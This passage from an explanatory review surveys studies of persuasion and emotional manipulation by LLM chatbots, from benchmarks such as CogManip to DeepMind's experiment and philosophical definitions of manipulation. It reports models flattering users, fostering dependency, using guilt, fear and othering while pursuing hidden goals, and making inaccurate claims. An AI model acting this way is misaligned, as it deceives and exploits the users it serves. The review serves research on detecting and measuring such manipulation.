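LLMs learn from human writing, so they might share this habit. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in conversations that don't call for persuasion. They turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, into opening questions. An LLM then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 answered in a total of 6,000 conversations, with either an ordinary prompt or an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

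The researchers labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques, and did the same for 372 highly rated human replies to the original posts. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the differences they report between groups.

| Technique | LLMs, ordinary prompt | LLMs, told to persuade | People on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
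| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | not reported | 10.5% |

Positive emotional appeals were the LLMs' sixth most common technique, apparently used in fewer than a fifth of replies. People made negative emotional appeals about 10 percentage points more often than the LLMs did, and cited the experience of non-experts about 8 points more often. People also used social norms and time pressure, which were rare or absent in the LLMs' replies, and only people made threats.

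Being told to persuade seems to affect LLMs and people differently. Rocklage's writers wrote more emotionally, while the LLMs gave more reasons, used more framing, and largely stopped inviting the user to think things over. Losing those invitations may matter more than a few extra emotional words to a user trying to make up their own mind.

The subject of the conversation made a large difference. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53 percent of replies, and affirmation, compliments and positive emotional appeals were also more common. Models differed too. Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals at a rate about 11 percentage points above the overall figure, while Claude Sonnet 4 stood out for its use of logic and evidence. The user's style of reply had less effect, although users who vented received more encouragement.

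Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 LLM replies, compared with 63 percent of human ones. This is less alarming than it sounds, because even explaining why the sky is blue involves giving reasons, which can count as a logical appeal. Chatbots also tend to write long answers, which leave room for more techniques. The large differences between techniques are more informative than the total.

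The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two experts labelled 53 LLM replies, and the researchers used these labels to choose an LLM to label the rest. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under study. They measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85 when all the experts' decisions were pooled but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so the experts probably agreed less about the rarer techniques.

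Whether a message persuades by the central or the peripheral route depends on the listener, although Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that LLMs use the central route and people the peripheral one. A user who accepts an answer because it contains impressive statistics, without considering whether they are relevant, has been persuaded by the peripheral route. A count of logical appeals therefore can't show that chatbots persuade people rationally.

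### Emotional words in persuasive arguments

Other researchers have given LLMs a position to argue for and then counted the kinds of words they used. For *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 12 models argue about subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. The newest models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers asked for emotional arguments in one prompt, rational arguments in another, and, in a baseline prompt, just arguments that would change someone's mind. They then used a program to calculate the share of words in categories such as anxiety, anger and insight.

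The emotional prompt produced the most emotional language and also the most words associated with thinking, including those that express insight and certainty. Evidently, a model can use many words of both kinds in the same text. The baseline arguments had the fewest emotional words overall, but in eight of the 12 models they had the most anger words. Some of the differences may arise because the emotional and rational prompts also described the reader's gender and personality, which the baseline prompt didn't.

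*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments by Claude 3 Opus with human-written arguments about the same 56 claims. The arguments came from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which the two sets were about equally persuasive. The LLM's arguments were about one school grade harder to read and contained more moral language, with an average score of 12.1 against 9.9 for the human arguments. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in the LLM's arguments and nine times in the human ones, and "dignity" appeared 60 times against nine, but people used "love" more often.

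These word counts are all multiples of three, and the 672 LLM entries work out to three for each claim under each of the experiment's four prompts. Each argument seems to appear in the data once for every person who read it. This wouldn't bias the averages much, but it would make the statistical tests look more certain than they should.

Carrasco-Farré found no difference in emotion, with average scores of 1.00 for the LLM and 0.98 for people. However, the measure adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so an argument with many of both can score the same as one with neither. The result shows that the two sets of arguments were about equally positive on balance, but it is weak evidence of how emotional they were. Some of the moral words could also work as emotional appeals, since "suffering" may well arouse pity.

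A later study, *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), did find a difference when it compared arguments by people and three LLMs on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The LLMs' arguments were more emotionally intense, particularly in words linked to anticipation and trust. They were also more respectful, more positive and better justified. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also reports that LLMs make essays more emotional and more analytical, while people draw more on personal experience.

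The studies mostly agree that LLMs tend to give more explicit reasons than people do, and the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which LLM arguments were more logical and factual than human ones. The studies disagree about emotion, probably largely because they counted different things. For example, a reply full of trust and encouragement scores high for emotional intensity but contains none of the negative appeals that Poungpeth and colleagues found more often among people. The anger words in *Mind What You Ask For* are harder to explain this way. They may reflect the subjects, since it is difficult to argue about the death penalty in positive language. On present evidence, chatbots in ordinary conversation use less fear, guilt and social pressure than people do, but more warmth.

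### Finding manipulation in a transcript

To tell whether a chatbot's emotional appeals were manipulative, a person or program has to judge how each message was used in its context. Counting emotional words or appeals doesn't show this.

Human coders read the conversation and mark the messages that fit a definition. They agree most when the definition is narrow and the situation is always the same. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), coders agreed almost perfectly on which replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative. Open conversations are harder to code. Annotators for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of manipulation among several speakers, found evasion and feigned innocence easier to recognise than intimidation. They also warned that people start to see manipulation everywhere if the collection contains too few ordinary conversations. One technique they had to label covers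 charm, emotional appeal and logical reasoning, so they couldn't tell from the type of appeal alone whether a message was manipulative.

Another option is a trained classifier, for which *MentalManip* (2024) supplies labelled examples from film dialogue. A classifier costs little to run, but its accuracy depends on how closely its training examples resemble the conversations it judges. Manipulative film characters often threaten and shout, while manipulation that keeps a lonely user talking to a chatbot is more likely to be sweet.

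Most of the newest benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, use an LLM as the judge. The LLM receives the definitions and the transcript and returns a label or a score. ChatbotManip covers eight strategies in four everyday settings. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses an unethical persuasion task and, if it accepts, which unethical strategies it uses. DarkBench covers chatbots' attempts to keep users engaged and their claims to have human qualities, so it includes some emotional expression as well as emotional appeals.

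*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in which a user wants emotional support or help with a decision, such as a purchase or a career choice. GPT-4o plays the user, with a personality and some psychological weaknesses, and the model under test plays the assistant. After four turns, another copy of GPT-4o reads the assistant's replies and written reasoning, then scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Five strategies involve emotion: two kinds of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), false urgency, encouraging dependency, and emotional blackmail.

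Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. Among the emotional strategies, one kind of sycophancy averaged above 3 points and dependency between 2 and 3, while false urgency and emotional blackmail averaged below 1. The models seem to flatter much more than they threaten, which fits the audit of ordinary conversations. Dependency and blackmail appeared mainly in later turns, so a test with only one question and answer would miss much of both.

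The total scores don't show how the models behave with ordinary users, because each scenario includes a hidden instruction that gives the assistant its main goal. The totals may also include strategies that aren't harmful. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for dependency and blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for obfuscation and tactical deception rose. The researchers suggest that the model was expressing itself more cautiously. If so, the judge sometimes scores cautious language as manipulation.

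Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user, played by GPT-4o, resisted, from 0 for giving in completely to 1 for full independence. These scores don't directly measure how people would respond. Resistance was lower where emotional blackmail was more common, with a correlation of −0.81, the strongest for any strategy. The correlation was calculated from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. Models that used more blackmail may have used more of other strategies too, so the correlation can't show that blackmail itself lowered resistance. Fake appeals to authority had a weaker correlation, but each additional point was associated with about twice as large a fall in resistance as for blackmail.

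### Why simulated persuadees mislead

Users simulated by LLMs are inexpensive, and researchers can subject them to emotional blackmail without harming anyone. They are useful for finding out what a chatbot will say. It is much riskier to rely on them to show what would work on a person, as DialogXpert did when it reported simulated donations.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared LLMs' judgments with those of posters on ChangeMyView, where users publicly acknowledge replies that have changed their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight LLMs, including GPT-5.5, then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed "their" view. Their agreement with the real posters was slight, with kappas from 0.08 to 0.18.

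Replies that relied on emotion alone had changed the human poster's mind in 41.67 percent of cases. On average, the LLMs' answers indicated persuasion in 24.34 percent of cases. A developer who tested an emotional chatbot only on simulated users might therefore underestimate its effect on people.

That comparison rests on only about 60 replies, the 1 percent that used emotion alone, so the human figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. People also found pure emotion less persuasive than average, since the study was designed so that half of all its replies had succeeded. The LLMs weren't always harder to persuade than people. They accepted replies that combined emotion with an appeal to credibility 49 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for people. When replies also included reasoning, the figures were 66 and 57 percent. So it would be a mistake to correct results from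 simulated users by assuming that real people are always more susceptible to emotion.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When the LLMs predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted 38 percent of the replies as the poster, but as an observer it wrongly accepted 9 percent and wrongly rejected 38 percent. A developer could make the same chatbot look dangerous or harmless by changing a few lines of the simulated user's instructions. Simulating users with several models may not help much, because the models generally agreed with one another more than with people.

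*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It used GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. LLM judges broadly followed the pattern of human judgments but missed some nuances. Rating how convincing an argument is may be easier for an LLM than pretending to hold an opinion and then deciding whether to give it up.

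Even in conversations with real people, detecting manipulation does not show that it influenced them. Researchers distinguish a model's propensity, the rate at which it uses manipulative cues, from its efficacy, the change it causes in people's beliefs or actions. Google DeepMind has measured both. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden goal, such as making the person more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

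The researchers then ran the transcripts through prompts from earlier manipulation research. The label from *MentalManip* had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the belief change, and so did PersuSafety's label for unethical strategies. PersuSafety's general rating of persuasiveness had a higher correlation, but only 0.14. GPT-4o produced all these scores, so specially trained classifiers might do somewhat better. When Shen and colleagues asked LLMs to predict the change in belief directly, the best correlation was higher, at 0.46, but the predictions were still wrong by about 14 points on average.

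## Do emotional appeals change what people believe and do?

Labels for manipulation predict belief change poorly, so researchers have to measure an emotional appeal's effect on the people who receive it. They can ask people which of two arguments sounds more convincing, record a belief before and after a conversation, or see whether someone gives money. An appeal can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. None of them tests whether a companion chatbot can use emotion to keep people chatting after they have said goodbye.

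### Studies in which emotion helped

Adler, Iacobelli and Gutstein (2016), in *Are You Convinced?*, report one of the most favourable results. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a person behind the scenes does the work that a computer program would later take over. This person, the wizard, tried to interest participants in learning Tai Chi through a web chat, using emotional and rational strategies, each in a positive and a negative version. Participants were more interested in Tai Chi after the chat than before it, and 69 percent printed a flyer with more information. Conversations with positive emotional strategies were more persuasive than those with rational ones, and Adler and colleagues suggest that designers of persuasive dialogue systems could use these emotional strategies.

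Tai Chi suits this approach because people can take it up for enjoyment, so a message that makes it sound attractive also gives them a reason to try it. Printing a flyer doesn't commit anyone to anything, and a human wizard can probably judge better than most programs when a cheerful remark will be welcome. The result is decent evidence that warmth can help with a pleasant suggestion that asks little of people, but extending it to politics or money would be risky.

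Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) found in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* that emotional political arguments were no more persuasive than factual ones. They used short exchanges from an online debating forum on subjects such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. Raters had already scored each exchange from −5 (purely emotional) to 5 (purely factual), and the researchers kept only those near the two ends. Online workers marked their opinion on a slider from −5 to 5, read either an exchange or a balanced professional summary of both sides, and then marked their opinion again.

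Among people without an extreme opinion, the slider moved by an average of 0.37 points after an emotional exchange and 0.39 after a factual one. Among people with an extreme opinion, the figures were 0.35 and 0.27. Neither kind of exchange had a clear advantage overall, and the slider moved more after the balanced summaries, by 0.62 and 0.50 points in the same two groups. Since those summaries argued for both sides, the averages presumably count movement in either direction. If so, some of the movement could be people failing to put the slider back in exactly the same place.

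Lukin and colleagues were mainly interested in personality. They measured five traits in each participant and trained a classifier to predict whether someone would move a long way towards "no", a long way towards "yes", or not far. Adding the five traits raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, but only from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones. Openness to experience was the most useful trait for predicting reactions to emotional exchanges, followed by conscientiousness and agreeableness.

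The experiment suggests that reactions to emotional arguments vary more with the reader's personality than reactions to factual ones do, so an average effect near zero could hide a group of people who respond strongly. The paper also concludes that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, but the experiment does not establish this. A trait can improve the predictions whether people who score high on it change their views more than others, less than others, or in a different direction.

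Both studies compared messages that differed in content as well as emotion. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* comes closer to isolating emotion. Each of its 250 test cases starts with two arguments for the same position, one emotional and one plain. GPT-4o toned down the emotional argument and made the plain one more emotional, without changing the claims in either. People judged which of the two arguments was more convincing in all four combinations of original and rewritten text. They never saw two versions of the same argument side by side, since that might have made them think about whether emotion *ought* to count. Other raters gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content.

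In 54 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the collection of arguments, changing the emotion left the verdict as it was. The rest varied a good deal by source:

- In three collections of British and German parliamentary speeches, more emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points.
- In arguments from an online debating portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, at roughly 18 percent each.
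- In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30 percent of cases and helped in 14 percent.

The researchers conclude that when emotion affects how convincing an argument is, it more often helps than hurts. This holds for most of the collections, but the net advantage across all five is only about two percentage points. The subject seems to matter more. The researchers suggest that the topics in the last collection called for factual evidence, which made emotion less useful or even a drawback.

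The raters also disagreed a lot, with all five people who judged a pair giving the same answer in at most 16 percent of cases. Someone who judges a close pair twice may well change their answer even without any rewriting, so part of the remaining 38 to 46 percent is probably noise. The experiment also treated all emotions alike. In earlier work by Greschner and Klinger, which the paper cites, joy and pride made arguments more convincing while anger made them less so, which fits the Tai Chi result. Charity fundraisers often try to evoke less pleasant feelings than joy and pride.

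### Guilt and giving in PersuasionForGood

Petrova and colleagues used their labels for the PersuasionForGood conversations to see which strategies were associated with donations. In the 104 conversations with at least one guilt-inducing line, 32.7 percent of persuadees donated, compared with 56.0 percent in the other 913. Of the 22 strategies common enough to test, guilt was the only one associated with significantly less giving after correcting for the number of tests.

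The paper also expresses this difference as an odds ratio, a common measure that is easy to misread. The odds of donating are the number of people who donated divided by the number who didn't. With guilt, 34 persuadees donated and 70 did not, so the odds were about 0.49. Without guilt, 511 donated and 402 did not, so the odds were about 1.27. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.38. People in the guilt conversations were 58 percent as likely to donate, not 38 percent, since 32.7 percent of them donated, compared with 56.0 percent of the others.

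Petrova and colleagues then adjusted for how positive and how interested the persuadee seemed during the conversation, and for whether the persuader had offered something in return, such as matching the gift. The odds ratio rose to 0.60 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.95). At that ratio, a persuadee who would otherwise have had a 56 percent chance of donating would have about a 43 percent chance. The adjustment removed nearly half of the original gap, and the upper end of the interval is close to 1, the value that indicates no association.

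Guilt may not explain even the smaller gap, because persuaders may try it as a last resort after polite requests fail. Suppose that 100 persuadees are keen and 100 are reluctant, and that 80 of the keen ones and 30 of the reluctant ones will donate whatever the persuader says. If persuaders try guilt on 20 of the reluctant people and 6 of them donate, the donation rate is 30 percent with guilt and 58 percent (104 of 180) without it. These hypothetical rates are similar to the real ones, even though guilt changed nobody's decision in the example.

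The timing of the guilt partly fits this explanation. When the first guilt-inducing line came early in the conversation, 45.9 percent of persuadees donated, compared with 34.3 percent when it came in the middle and 15.6 percent when it came late. A persuader who is running out of ideas would be likely to turn to guilt late, and only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt. The donation rate with early guilt was still ten percentage points lower than with no guilt, but there were only 37 early-guilt conversations, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

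Even with an adjustment for the persuadee's mood, the true effect could be larger or smaller than 0.60 suggests. Petrova and colleagues averaged mood and interest over the whole conversation, including the part after the guilt-inducing line. If guilt put people off and they then sounded annoyed, the adjustment would remove some of the effect it was meant to isolate. If the labels missed reluctance that people were too polite to express, some of the gap would still reflect that reluctance.

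Persuadees replied less positively to guilt than to persuasive messages in general. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), their next message averaged 0.02 after a guilt-inducing line, 0.19 after a fear appeal, and 0.37 after persuasive messages in general. Reactance would explain this, but a persuadee who was already irritated would probably have answered coldly too.

Three LLMs labelled the conversations, and each one's labels produced a gap of 23 or 24 percentage points. That consistency is reassuring, but their labels differed on which conversations contained guilt. One LLM found it in 104 conversations and the others in 35 and 36, with only 16 in common. The similar gaps also can't rule out reverse causation, because all three LLMs labelled the same conversations with the same donations.

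Reverse causation can also make a strategy look more effective than it is. When persuaders offered something in return, 72.2 percent of persuadees donated, compared with 52.2 percent otherwise. But the paper's example of such an offer begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which sounds like a reply to someone who has just agreed to give. As a group, milder emotional appeals, such as appeals to empathy and stories about children, showed no clear association with giving. By the paper's approximate measure, all the strategy categories together accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in who donated.

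Randomly assigning people to different kinds of message rules out reverse causation. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* with 344 people and a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot spent three minutes asking for donations to an invented wildlife charity, in either an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. Before the chat, some participants saw a computer-generated picture of a polar bear and her cubs, in either a happy or a distressing scene, and others saw no picture. Afterwards, each person decided how much of an imaginary ten euros to give.

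People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, felt closer to it and thought it more competent, but they gave no more to its charity. People who had seen no picture gave more and reported more empathy with the cause than people who had seen one. These results suggest that trust and warmth are not reliable measures of persuasion. Donations and persuasiveness ratings also diverged in *Refine and Imitate*.

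The experiment used imaginary money, which is easier to give away than real money. It also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell whether both tones raised donations or neither did. Participants in a trial run had found the chatbot's repeated requests pushy, so the researchers made it explain more and repeat itself less, which removed much of the pressure from the test of emotional tone.

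### Google DeepMind's study of manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind, which measured both propensity and efficacy. It involved 10,101 people, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a question about public policy, investment or health and gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided people at random into three groups of about equal size:

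- One group talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Another group talked with the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to use such cues. Its instructions also told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The control group had no chatbot and turned over a set of cards with short arguments or reviews, which also favoured one side.

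After at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards, people gave their opinion again. Those who started neutral or on the favoured side counted as changed if their belief grew stronger toward that side, while those who started on the other side had to cross the midpoint.

Everyone then had two chances to act on their opinion. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and give some of their bonus, worth three dollars in the United States, to a campaigning organisation. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with less risk of side effects, and could then ask for a consultation or give up part of their bonus for a trial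 pack. The organisations, funds and supplements were invented, as the researchers explained afterwards, but at the time people believed they were spending real money.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having an LLM search the chatbot's replies for eight cues. Two of these, appeals to guilt and appeals to fear, are plainly emotional. Another, "othering and maligning", means casting some group as outsiders or disparaging it. The other five are false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. They ran this search only on the policy conversations because they had checked the LLM's accuracy only on that subject.

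At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a goal, so a model can evidently use these cues without being told to manipulate. The most common were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

The extra cues made surprisingly little difference to people. This table shows which groups differed clearly.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
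|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew stronger | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the one told to manipulate did best | The chatbot with only a goal did worse than the cards |
| Belief switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The chatbot told to manipulate did best |
| Petition or adviser | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
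| Own bonus money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

Cues were counted only in the policy conversations. There, the chatbot told to manipulate used them in more than three times as many replies as the other chatbot, but did no better on any of the four outcomes. Instructions to manipulate had some effect on the strength of investment beliefs and on how many people switched supplements. Because cues were not counted in those conversations, it is unclear whether emotional pressure was responsible.

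This is good evidence that adding manipulative cues to a one-sided conversation does not reliably make it more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the cues have no effect. Although cues appeared in only 8.8 percent of the goal-only chatbot's replies, many people who talked with it must have seen at least one, so the experiment compared more cues with fewer rather than with none. The two sets of instructions also differed in what they allowed the model to make up.

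Akbulut and colleagues then looked at which cues were associated with changes in people's beliefs or actions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to show less change, while those with othering, or attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, tended to show more change in belief. These results come from the corrected version of the paper, which the team issued after finding an error in how it had filtered the data. Othering can stir up anger or contempt, so if these patterns are real, unpleasant emotions don't always backfire.

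The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of cue-outcome pairs they tested. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty will look significant even when no real correlation exists. The model also chose when to use each cue, so it may have used fear or guilt with people who were already resisting. The guilt finding matches PersuasionForGood, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same reverse causation could have produced both results.

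How well the chatbots worked depended heavily on the subject and the country. They did best on investment, perhaps because a conversation helps people understand an unfamiliar choice, and worst on health, where people found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they were written as reviews by other users of the supplements. If so, a few personal testimonials did about as well as a chatbot. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every outcome, so a finding about guilt or fear among Americans may not hold elsewhere.

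### Facts and stories in political conversations

If emotional pressure adds so little, something else must make these conversations persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

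For each conversation, the researchers chose one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others prescribed a strategy from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or concentrating on facts and evidence. One used moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds. Another used deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their own experience.

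The prompt for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that simply told the model to be persuasive. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the basic prompt by more than 1.4 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* likewise reports that chatbots offering facts were more persuasive than those telling good stories. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, but they may still have changed people's opinions, since the basic prompt already worked well.

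Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that led the models to make more of these claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. Across all conditions, including different models and types of training, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. They did not vary the number of claims directly, so longer or more confident answers might explain part of this relationship.

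The experiment showed that instructing a model to pack in evidence works better than instructing it to tell stories or to draw people out about their experiences. It did not show that reason persuades better than emotion, because it compared the instructions given to models, not the sentences they wrote. A model told to give evidence can still choose facts that arouse pity or fear, such as the figures on Syrian children in PersuasionForGood.

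Stories may work differently when the person being persuaded tells them. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied 266 people, most of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot while the others read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely shifted, while the chatbots moved substantially towards their opponents' positions. A change on either side was most likely to follow exchanges in which the person had told a personal story. Talking about one's own life may loosen an opinion, or people who were already willing to reconsider may have been more willing to talk about themselves. The poor results of deep canvassing, which asks for such stories, make the first explanation harder to accept for chatbots.

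The most persuasive models made less accurate claims when they were prompted to use facts and evidence. An LLM with web search checked more than 466,000 claims from the conversations and rated 81 percent as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78 percent with the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. A model told to keep producing evidence apparently runs out of good evidence and then uses worse evidence. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so later ones may do better.

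The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary prompt for facts. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to test the idea properly. They found stronger evidence when they controlled for the total number of claims, where they saw no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. Listeners who can't tell a false statistic from a true one are probably persuaded about equally by both.

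Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reached a similar conclusion about elections. Their chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The chatbots persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence, and rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

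The team looked for 27 strategies in the conversations. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that giving factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. This part of the evidence is correlational because the chatbots chose their own strategies, and they used emotional appeals too seldom for the effect to be easy to judge. They might also have made these appeals badly or to the wrong people.

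In a further test, the researchers restricted the chatbots' choice of tactics by preventing them from using facts and evidence. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that this reduced their persuasive effect by more than half, so facts accounted for most of it. The chatbots still persuaded people somewhat, and this remaining effect must have come from whatever else they could use, whether emotion, appeals to values or plain reasoning.

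These findings are at odds with how campaigns usually operate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that campaign emails, advertisements and automated calls rely heavily on fear, anger, hope and solidarity. Campaigns may be mistaken about what changes minds, but more likely they also want to get existing supporters to donate or vote. An angry email has a few seconds to do that, whereas a chatbot has several minutes to answer a sceptic's objections.

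The participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effects might be different in a real campaign. The warning may have weakened emotional appeals more than factual ones, because people can check an unemployment figure even if they distrust the chatbot, but a touching story is much easier to dismiss when they know it is meant to persuade them.

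## When does an emotional appeal become manipulation?

How effective an emotional appeal is doesn't determine whether it is an attempt at manipulation, so experiments on donations and opinions can't settle which appeals are manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys several definitions that philosophers have proposed. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, defends one of them.

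Three invented cases help to show where the definitions differ:

- A charity's chatbot truthfully reports how many children a war has killed or injured, and asks for a small donation to help the survivors.
- A health chatbot is talking with a patient who hesitates over a medicine that would help her. It tells her that without the medicine she will probably have a stroke within a year. Her real risk is about 2 percent, and the medicine would halve it.
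- A user tells a companion chatbot, one that a company offers as a friend or partner, that she is going to bed. It replies, "I exist solely for you."

Most people would probably find the charity's appeal fair and the companion's message manipulative, and be less sure about the medicine.

### Getting around a person's reasoning

The common claim that manipulation "bypasses" reason is too narrow if taken literally. It would cover only influence that produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising are popularly imagined to do. None of the three cases fits that description. The patient hears a claim about her health and acts sensibly given what she now believes. The user understands the companion's message, perhaps feels a pang, and decides whether to stay. The literal reading would also exclude guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail,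 since the target of each still makes a decision.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which covers far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, moral arguments that ask people to imagine being on the receiving end, and dressing up for a job interview. The charity's appeal would also count, to the extent that pity moved the donor. One could avoid this by treating some emotional appeals as rational, but then we would need a way to identify them, which the definition was supposed to provide.

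Other philosophers say that manipulators "subvert" reason by interfering with it or exploiting its weaknesses. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes officials who want more power and frighten the public before proposing a security law. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety, so they judge the law badly. The health chatbot does something similar to the patient. But a manipulator doesn't have to stir up any feeling. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor who wants to put a patient off a treatment tells her that 10 percent of patients die, rather than that 90 percent survive. Both statements are true, and the doctor relies on an existing quirk in the patient's thinking.

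### Feelings that don't fit

Noggle begins *Manipulative Actions* (1996) by observing that ordinarily moral people, who would never assault or rob anyone, often manipulate their friends and relatives. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it is inappropriate to the situation. Attention also falls short when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

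This account is useful because it sorts emotional appeals by what they make people feel and why. Sadness is an appropriate response to the deaths of children, so the charity's appeal is acceptable. The patient ends up with a false belief and far more fear than a 2 percent risk warrants. The companion's user may feel guilty, as if she were abandoning someone who depends on her, but her guilt is misplaced if there is nobody to abandon.

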